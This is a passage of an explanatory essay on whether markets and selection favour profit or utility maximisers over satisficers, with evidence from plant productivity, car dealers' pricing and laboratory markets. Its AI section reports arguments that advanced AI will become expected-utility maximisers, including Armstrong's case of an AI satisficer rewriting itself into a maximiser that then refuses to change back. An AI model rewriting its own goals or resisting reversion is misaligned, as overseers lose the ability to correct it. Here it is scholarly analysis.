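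A consumer who is safe from Dutch books may still do badly by her own standards. If the consumer in the table starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units, competitive trading leaves her with 3, 2 and 1. Laibson shows that she is worse off according to her preferences on each of the three days. But she still has 6 units in total, so selection acting on resources would not remove her.

People can also lose money in competitive markets through charges they do not expect. Laibson describes a model that he and Xavier Gabaix published in 2006. Suppose a bank account costs $100 a year to provide, and half of customers fail to foresee $80 in extra fees. Competing banks will break even if they charge $60 for the account. Customers who overlook the fees pay $140. Those who know about the fees pay $60 and avoid them with effort worth perhaps $10. A bank that advertised a price of $100 with no extra fees would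 attract neither group, since a customer who had learned about the fees would do better to keep the $60 account and avoid them.

The banks make no profit in this example, but selection could still work against customers who overlook the fees, because they lose wealth to customers who notice them. This would be selection for accurate beliefs rather than for expected-utility maximisation, since someone who maximises expected utility but has never heard of the fees loses just as much.

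Rubinstein and Spiegler (2008), in *Money Pumps in the Market*, study people who buy a lottery if the one earlier buyer they observe did well. For example, a lottery that gains its buyer $1 with 99 per cent probability and otherwise loses $200 has an average loss of $1.01, but 99 onlookers out of 100 will see a winner and buy. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that a market can exploit such people through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Unlike Laibson and Yariv's consumers, who may misjudge their own future behaviour, these buyers misjudge what they are buying, and competition among sellers need not correct that mistake.

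### Preferences with gaps

The money-pump argument is weakest for the completeness axiom, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or to be indifferent between them. Simon's job seeker may do neither, because he has never decided how much salary a better climate is worth. He then has a gap in his preferences, which is different from indifference. If he were indifferent between two jobs, any small improvement to one, such as an extra $10, would settle the choice, but if he cannot compare them, it may not.

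Gustafsson describes a possible money pump for incomplete preferences. Someone who cannot rank an apple against an orange holds the apple. A trader offers her the orange for it, then offers to trade the apple back for the orange plus a small payment. Since she has no preference against either trade, she may accept both and end up paying for the apple she started with. But she may also refuse either one. If she accepts each offer with a probability of one half, she pays only a quarter of the time, and another quarter of the time she ends up with the orange and pays nothing.

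Gustafsson concedes that this is a poor way to make money but argues that her preferences are still irrational. He reasons that if a series of choices is irrational but no single choice in it is irrational, the fault must lie in the preferences or beliefs behind the choices.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that agents with gaps can easily protect themselves by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Under this policy, the person who gave up the apple for the orange refuses the second trade. She had no preference for the apple less the payment over the orange, so refusing does not go against any of her preferences. Thornley proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The professor with cyclic preferences,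 by contrast, had to refuse a contract she preferred in order to follow her version of the rule.

Thornley was replying to writers on AI safety who claimed that "coherence theorems" show that any agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. He points out that the theorems they cite do not show this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem connect axioms with a utility function and do not concern losses. Dutch-book theorems about probability restrict an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley also notes that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they do not show that an agent with incomplete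 preferences must satisfy those axioms.

One objection is that the policy makes choices depend on options that no longer exist, which Gustafsson's assumption about open options rules out. Two people holding identical oranges and facing the same offer would have to choose differently if only one of them had given up an apple. This may be a defect in a theory of rationality, but it doesn't let anyone exploit the agent. A more practical difficulty is that the agent must remember what it has turned down, perhaps over thousands of trades.

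John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, replied in 2023 that agents with gaps in their preferences miss other gains. Suppose someone cannot rank a job in Paris against one in Rome, and adding $100 to either would not settle it. A coin toss gives her one of the jobs, and she may then swap it for the other job plus $100. Always swapping is clearly better than never swapping, because it gives her the same even chance of each job plus $100. Yet after the toss she has no preference for swapping, and Thornley's policy does not require her to swap.

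Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences would gain by committing themselves in advance, and would come to behave as if their preferences were complete. A defender of incomplete preferences can reply that always swapping doesn't conflict with any of an agent's preferences, so the agent can adopt that plan and still be unable to compare Paris with Rome. If the $100 affects growth, selection will favour people who swap, whether or not they can compare the two cities.

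### The argument applied to artificial agents

Omohundro argued in 2007 that self-improving AI systems would come to maximise expected utility because any other way of choosing leaves them open to losses. Yudkowsky makes a similar claim, using an example in which Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and an orange, three apples fewer than she started with. Yudkowsky argues that an agent that never wastes what it wants in this way must behave as if it had consistent exchange rates between all the things it values. He acknowledges that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but thinks people might be unable to detect the remaining inconsistencies in a machine much more intelligent than they are.

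The research group AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), reached a more cautious conclusion. It found that there is some pressure on advanced AI systems to become more consistent, but no necessity, and that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. For the risk of loss to change a system without outside intervention, it argued, something like four conditions must hold:

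- The system can detect the inconsistency.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough for the system to give the problem priority.
- The loss motivates it to become consistent. (It might instead conclude that losing the money was fine, since it wanted each of the trades.)
- It can change its own preferences.

These conditions apply to an agent that reforms itself. Selection works by removing agents that lose, whether or not they notice their losses. For this to happen, consistent rivals must exist, and exploitation must be frequent enough to outweigh whatever disadvantage those rivals incur by being consistent. AI Impacts also points out that consistency alone rules out no behaviour, since for any history of actions, some utility function ranks it above every other.

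In 2021 Wentworth proposed that researchers look for "selection theorems", which would describe what kinds of agent a process such as evolution, a market or AI training tends to produce in a broad range of environments. Blume and Easley's results about which traders survive have roughly this form, since they start from a process that redistributes wealth and derive which rules prevail. Money-pump arguments start from a standard of rationality, so they do not show which agents a given process will produce.

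Armstrong argued in 2011 that an artificial satisficer might turn itself into a maximiser. Suppose it accepts any action with an expected pay-off of at least 100, and rewriting itself as a maximiser would yield 130. It then has no reason to resist rewriting itself, though it has no reason to prefer it either, since staying as it is may also yield 100. A maximiser would normally refuse to change back, because it expects to get less as a satisficer. If 1 per cent of the remaining satisficers made the change each period and none changed back, 37 per cent of the original satisficers would remain after 100 periods and fewer than 1 per cent after 500. The population would shift towards maximisers even if both types grew equally fast. A satisficer would resist the change only if the resources used or risks taken in rewriting itself brought the expected pay-off below 100, or if its standard for an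 acceptable action included remaining a satisficer.

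## What the evidence from firms and experiments shows

If selection among firms is strong, inefficient firms should shrink or close, and the firms that remain in an industry should perform about equally well. A better method may give one firm a large lead, but the lead should not last. If selection is weak, or if satisficing firms can survive it, large gaps in performance can persist, and a firm's efficiency may have little to do with its growth. Economists have checked these predictions against the records of factories and shops, studied how firms make particular decisions, and run small markets in laboratories.

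### Productivity gaps within industries

A plant's total factor productivity is the amount it produces from a given combination of labour, capital and materials. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) cites his earlier comparison of American manufacturing plants within narrowly defined industries. On average, the plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produced 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Syverson added in the *NBER Reporter* (2012) that researchers had found even larger gaps in other sectors and countries. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the ratio is close to seven.

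A gap this large gives selection plenty of variation to act on. Suppose two plants start with equal output, one is 92 per cent more productive, and its output grows relative to the other's by only a tenth of that advantage, 9.2 per cent, each year. After 25 years, the less productive plant's share of their combined output will have fallen from half to a tenth. If productivity gaps lasted and had even this small an effect on growth, few plants would stay so far behind for long.

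The gaps last, though individual plants move up and down. In the studies that Syverson surveyed, a plant typically kept 60 to 80 per cent of its advantage or handicap from one year to the next. Baily (1992) found that being at the top often gives a plant advantages that help it stay there. The study was testing a contrary suggestion, by a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that leading plants become complacent and lose their lead, as satisficers might.

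More recent statistics do not suggest that the productivity gaps are closing. The US Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publish measures of productivity differences within industries, covering manufacturing from 1987 to 2021. The Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* describes the differences researchers have found as large and persistent. For retailing, *National Chains and Trends in Retail Productivity Dispersion* (2025) reports that the gap between stores at the bottom and in the middle of the productivity distribution widened between 1987 and 2017, although competition from chains and online shops might have been expected to remove the least productive stores.

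### Whether better firms grow

Many studies have found that more productive plants are more likely to grow and less likely to close, so selection does operate. But it acts on profit, and a less efficient firm can make more profit. Suppose two bakeries each have costs of $950 a day. One makes 1,000 loaves a day and sells them for $1 each. The other makes only 800, but sells them for $1.50 each because it is next to a station. The second bakery is less efficient, but it earns $250 a day while the first earns $50, so it can more easily afford to expand.

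Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Syverson separated the two in 2008 by studying plants that make nearly uniform products, such as concrete and sugar, for which they had data on quantities and prices. Physically more efficient plants tended to charge lower prices, and differences in demand mattered more for survival than differences in physical efficiency. This is compatible with Friedman's argument, which concerns profit, but it weakens the further claim that competition selects the most efficient producers. The usual statistics measure output by its sales value, so they would rank the second bakery as the more productive.

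The link from profit to growth is weak too. In 2010, Giulio Bottazzi and colleagues compared manufacturing firms in Italy and France and found wide, persistent differences in productivity and profitability that did little to explain which firms grew. Friedman's argument requires higher profit to lead to faster growth, and in these firms it often did not. Ryan Decker, Haltiwanger, Ron Jarmin and Javier Miranda reported in 2020 that employment at US plants responded less to productivity than it had in earlier decades, although differences in productivity had grown.

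Selection also has less effect when advantages fade. Suppose a plant's higher productivity initially makes it grow 4 percentage points a year faster than its rivals, but this advantage shrinks by a fifth every year. The extra growth adds up to about 20 points over the plant's lifetime, leaving it about 22 per cent larger than it would have been without the advantage. If the advantage never faded, the plant would be about seven times as large after 50 years as it would have been without it. Productivity gaps within an industry can therefore stay wide even if the most productive plants always grow fastest, because different plants take the lead over time.

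Competition may narrow productivity differences between firms without driving any of them out of business. Syverson found in 2004 that ready-mixed concrete plants in denser local markets, where builders can easily switch supplier, were more productive on average and differed less in productivity. Matthew Backus concluded in 2020 that competition had raised productivity in the industry mainly by changing what happened inside firms, although selection could also produce the pattern Syverson found.

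### Why gaps can last without satisficing

Maximisers can differ in productivity if they bought their equipment at different times. Suppose a product sells for $9, and making it with a new machine costs $5 a unit to run and $4 a unit to pay for the machine. A factory with an old machine has running costs of $8 a unit. Its owner does better to keep the old machine while it still works, because it earns $1 a unit above running costs and a new one would only break even. For as long as the machine lasts, the old factory uses more labour and materials per unit than its newer rivals, although every owner is maximising profit.

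Market power can have a similar effect. A concrete plant with high costs can survive if it has no rival within driving distance. Governments can also keep productivity unequal. In one explanation described by Earle (2016), taxes on output or inputs differ between firms, so some efficient firms stay smaller than they should be and some inefficient ones stay larger.

Some of the gap reflects how well managers run their plants. Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017), in *What Drives Differences in Management?*, surveyed 32,000 American manufacturing plants about structured management practices. Differences in these practices accounted for about a fifth of the spread in productivity, roughly as much as research and development and twice as much as information technology. A manager content with adequate results may not bother to introduce better practices, but a maximiser might also do without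 them because introducing them takes time and money. About 40 per cent of the variation in management was between plants in the same firm. Competition between firms cannot easily remove a badly run plant if its owner can support it with profits from other plants.

Small productivity gaps between firms would not prove that firms maximise, either, because all of them could be falling short of the best they could do by similar amounts. In the example based on Winter's model, all firms were equally productive while they used the $10 method.

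### How used-car dealers set prices

Evidence about how firms decide can distinguish satisficing from some of these alternatives. Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, followed two models of used BMW on a large German website for 15 months from December 2010. They traced the prices of 16,356 cars offered by 628 dealers, from first listing to last.

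They describe the dealers' behaviour with a three-parameter rule. The dealer chooses a starting price within the range of prices that others ask for matching cars, keeps it for a certain number of days, and changes it by a certain amount if the car has not sold. The price serves as an aspiration level, because the dealer accepts the first customer willing to pay it. On average, dealers started 46 per cent of the way from the lowest price for a matching car to the highest. Those who changed their prices waited 33 days and cut them by 3.4 per cent. If matching cars cost between €23,000 and €27,000, such a dealer would ask €24,840 at first and about €24,000 a month later.

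| Pricing pattern | Share of dealers | Share of cars |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts at regular intervals, after 24 days on average | 51 per cent | 64 per cent |
| Cuts after 47 days, then 40, then 37 | 27 per cent | 31 per cent |
| No change in price | 19 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Other | 3 per cent | 2 per cent |

The first three groups make up the 97 per cent of dealers who, according to Artinger and Gigerenzer, use an aspiration-level rule. The third group is weak evidence for this because its members had only about four cars each in the sample, and some of those cars may have sold before the dealer would have cut the price. A price that never changes is also compatible with almost any theory. The first two groups contain 78 per cent of dealers but sold 95 per cent of the cars.

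In separate interviews with 55 dealers, 88 per cent said they reconsidered prices at fixed intervals, but about 70 per cent said they looked at online prices or market surveys before deciding how much to change a price.

A maximiser who does not know what customers will pay may also start high and cut the price later, as Edward Lazear showed in a 1986 model of clearance sales. Suppose all customers would pay the same amount for a car, but the dealer knows only that this amount is equally likely to be anywhere between €20,000 and €30,000. If the car fails to sell at retail, the dealer can sell it to the trade for €20,000. If there is time to try only one retail price, the best choice is €25,000, which brings in an average of €2,500 more than the trade price. If there is time to try two, and waiting costs nothing, the dealer should ask about €26,700 and then €23,300, which brings in an average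 of about €3,300 more than the trade price. Falling prices therefore do not show that dealers satisfice.

Artinger and Gigerenzer's "cheap twins" are harder to reconcile with this kind of maximising. For 14 per cent of cars, the same dealer was offering a matching car at a different price on the same day. The rule explains this because one car had been for sale longer and its price had already come down. A maximiser who had learned from the first car that the price was too high would also have asked less for the second. But some twins may not have been identical. Artinger and Gigerenzer matched cars on 27 advertised attributes, with mileage rounded to 10,000 kilometres, and buyers who inspect both cars may see differences that the advertisements omit.

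The dealers adapted the rule to their surroundings only to a limited extent. Each additional competitor in the region shortened the wait before a price cut by about 3 per cent, which is consistent with dealers learning faster when they can observe more prices. The number of competitors had no detectable effect on the starting price. Together, local conditions, the type of dealership and the cars it sold explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in waiting times.

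### How profitable the dealers' rule is

Artinger and colleagues argue that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the probabilities are known, but can do better when they are not. The car market seems a good place to look for this advantage, because dealers see few matching cars and supply changes quickly. Artinger and Gigerenzer compared the dealers' rule with a strategy from Hal Varian's 1980 model, in which some customers compare all prices and buy the cheapest product, while others buy without comparing. Sellers in the model choose prices at random within a range, so rivals cannot reliably undercut them.

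Varian's model correctly predicted that average prices and the spread of prices would rise with the number of matching cars. It did not describe how individual dealers set prices, since 97 per cent of price changes were cuts and random pricing would produce about as many increases as cuts. Artinger and Gigerenzer estimate that the dealers made an average profit of 18 per cent and would have made 7 per cent with Varian's strategy.

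Part of this difference may come from how Artinger and Gigerenzer calculated the two figures. The formula for Varian's strategy divides the profit from customers who do not compare prices by the number of matching cars. With the costs and customers they assume, it gives a profit of 9 per cent of the highest acceptable price when there are two matching cars, and 3.6 per cent when there are five. For the dealers' figure, they treated each car as sold at its last advertised price, although some cars may have sold for less after bargaining or not sold at all.

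Varian's strategy is also an easy benchmark to beat. It is the best reply to rivals who also follow it in a market that never changes. Varian designed the model to explain price differences, not to advise dealers. A profit-maximising dealer would adjust prices as new information arrived, perhaps with software. Artinger and Gigerenzer leave the comparison with such methods to future research. Their results show that a satisficing rule can be common and profitable in a competitive trade, but not that it would survive against a good optimiser.

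### A choice with a known best answer

Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026) test profit maximisation more directly in *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, another study of car dealers. Each year from 2017 to 2019, a large manufacturer let its American dealers pay $40,000 for a contract with high bonuses per car, pay $20,000 for one with low bonuses, or take neither.

In 2018 and 2019 the cheap contract was never the most profitable choice, whatever the dealer sold, because the expensive one paid exactly twice as much. A dealer that would earn $50,000 in bonuses from the cheap contract would net $30,000 after paying for it, but $60,000 from the expensive one. If the cheap contract would bring in only $15,000, the dealer should take neither.

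Over the whole period, participating dealers failed to choose the most profitable option in 20 per cent of cases, and lost $18,453 a year on average when they did. The most common mistake was to take the cheap contract. Some of these dealers may have been cautious, since the expensive contract can lose twice as much, and all of them had to choose before they knew the year's sales. But uncertainty does not explain every mistake. Among dealers who lost between $10,000 and $20,000 by choosing the expensive contract over the cheap one, the typical dealer would have needed to expect sales to grow by at least 30 per cent to justify that choice. Sales grew by more than 30 per cent in only 4 per cent of cases.

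Dealers made fewer mistakes where they faced more competition, but even in the most competitive quarter of the sample the mistake rate was 17 per cent. Huffman and colleagues estimate that it would be 16 per cent under perfect competition and 34 per cent under monopoly. A dealer's choices tended to improve when its local market became more competitive, although not all the estimates of this effect were statistically significant.

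The improvement came from dealers that stayed open, not from the closure of badly run ones. During the study 11 per cent of dealers closed, but leaving them out hardly changed the results, and dealers did not close more often in more competitive markets. Huffman and colleagues conclude that competition made surviving dealers pay closer attention. This is closer to Winter's model, in which falling profits make firms search for better methods, than to Alchian's travellers, who never change their route.

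Three years is a short time for selection, and the mistakes may be too small to close a business. The bonus contracts paid dealers an average of $298,265 a year, so a typical mistake cost about 6 per cent of that. Manufacturers' bonuses usually make up 15 to 20 per cent of a dealer's gross profit, which suggests a loss of around 1 per cent of gross profit. Selection might remove such dealers over several decades if they kept making the same mistake, but competition seems to make some of them correct it first.

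Dealers who opened during the study made mistakes in 33 per cent of cases, against 20 per cent for established dealers. This difference could arise because dealers learn or because bad decision-makers close early. The data do not show that the mistaken dealers were satisficers. Of the dealers who stayed in the scheme, 89 per cent kept the same type of contract from one year to the next. A dealer who was content with last year's bonus would do this, but so would one whose choice was already the best.

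### Markets in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can give every participant the same technology and information, which removes several of the rival explanations. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder went further and replaced human traders with computer programs that made random offers. The programs could not buy above what a good was worth to them or sell below its cost. Even so, the market achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade. Most of the gains that economists might have attributed to maximising came from the market's rules and the traders' budgets.

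In *Satisficing in sales competition* (2009), Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues studied individual decisions by pairing 128 students as firms that sold the same product, with new pairs in each of 24 rounds. Demand could be low, medium or high, and each student chose an output for all three cases. The students also predicted the other firm's output and stated the profit they aspired to. Berninghaus and colleagues counted a student as satisficing if the expected profit in every case was at least as high as the aspiration.

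In the first 12 rounds, students who did not meet this condition had to revise their answers until they did, and they usually changed their aspirations rather than their outputs or predictions. In the last 12 rounds they were free to ignore the condition, but 48 per cent met it consistently, in at least the last nine rounds. Only about 3 per cent of decisions were fully optimal, meaning that the student chose the best output given the prediction and aspired to all the profit it would bring.

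Average outputs were still close to what maximisers would produce. In the first half of the experiment they were 4.1, 8.3 and 15.1 units for the three levels of demand, against Cournot outputs of 4, 8 and 16. As in the car market, a model of maximisers described the average much better than it described individuals.

The experiment's definition of satisficing is easy to meet. Maximisers meet it too, and anyone else can by aspiring to less. The students also had a reason to set low aspirations, because their earnings depended on them half the time. A student whose profit reached the aspiration received the aspiration, not the profit. If the profit fell short, the student received the highest aspiration it did reach among those stated for the three levels of demand. Suppose a student thinks profit is equally likely to be 50 or 78, and would receive 16 after falling short. Aspiring to the average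 of 64 then earns 40 on average, while aspiring to 50 earns 50 for certain. A maximiser could therefore choose a low aspiration. Rounding may also explain some failures to choose the best output, since outputs had to be whole numbers and the exact best reply to an odd number was always a fraction.

Like Oprea's experiment on withdrawing cash, this one shows only how people behave before selection acts on them. Chad Kendall and Oprea tested selection in 2018. Their subjects divided their wealth between consumption and two securities whose values depended on the answer to a difficult reasoning problem. Subjects who misunderstood the problem would tend to buy the wrong security. In theory, they could still survive by investing more of their wealth, as the optimist did in Blume and Easley's market with a single asset.

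Most subjects had badly biased beliefs and also consumed too much, while the minority with accurate beliefs consumed close to the best amount. Overconsumption therefore added to the disadvantage of biased beliefs rather than offsetting it, and Kendall and Oprea regard the result as strong support for the market selection hypothesis. That support depends on biased beliefs going together with high consumption. A bias that made people save more, such as overestimating the return on every investment, could have the opposite effect.
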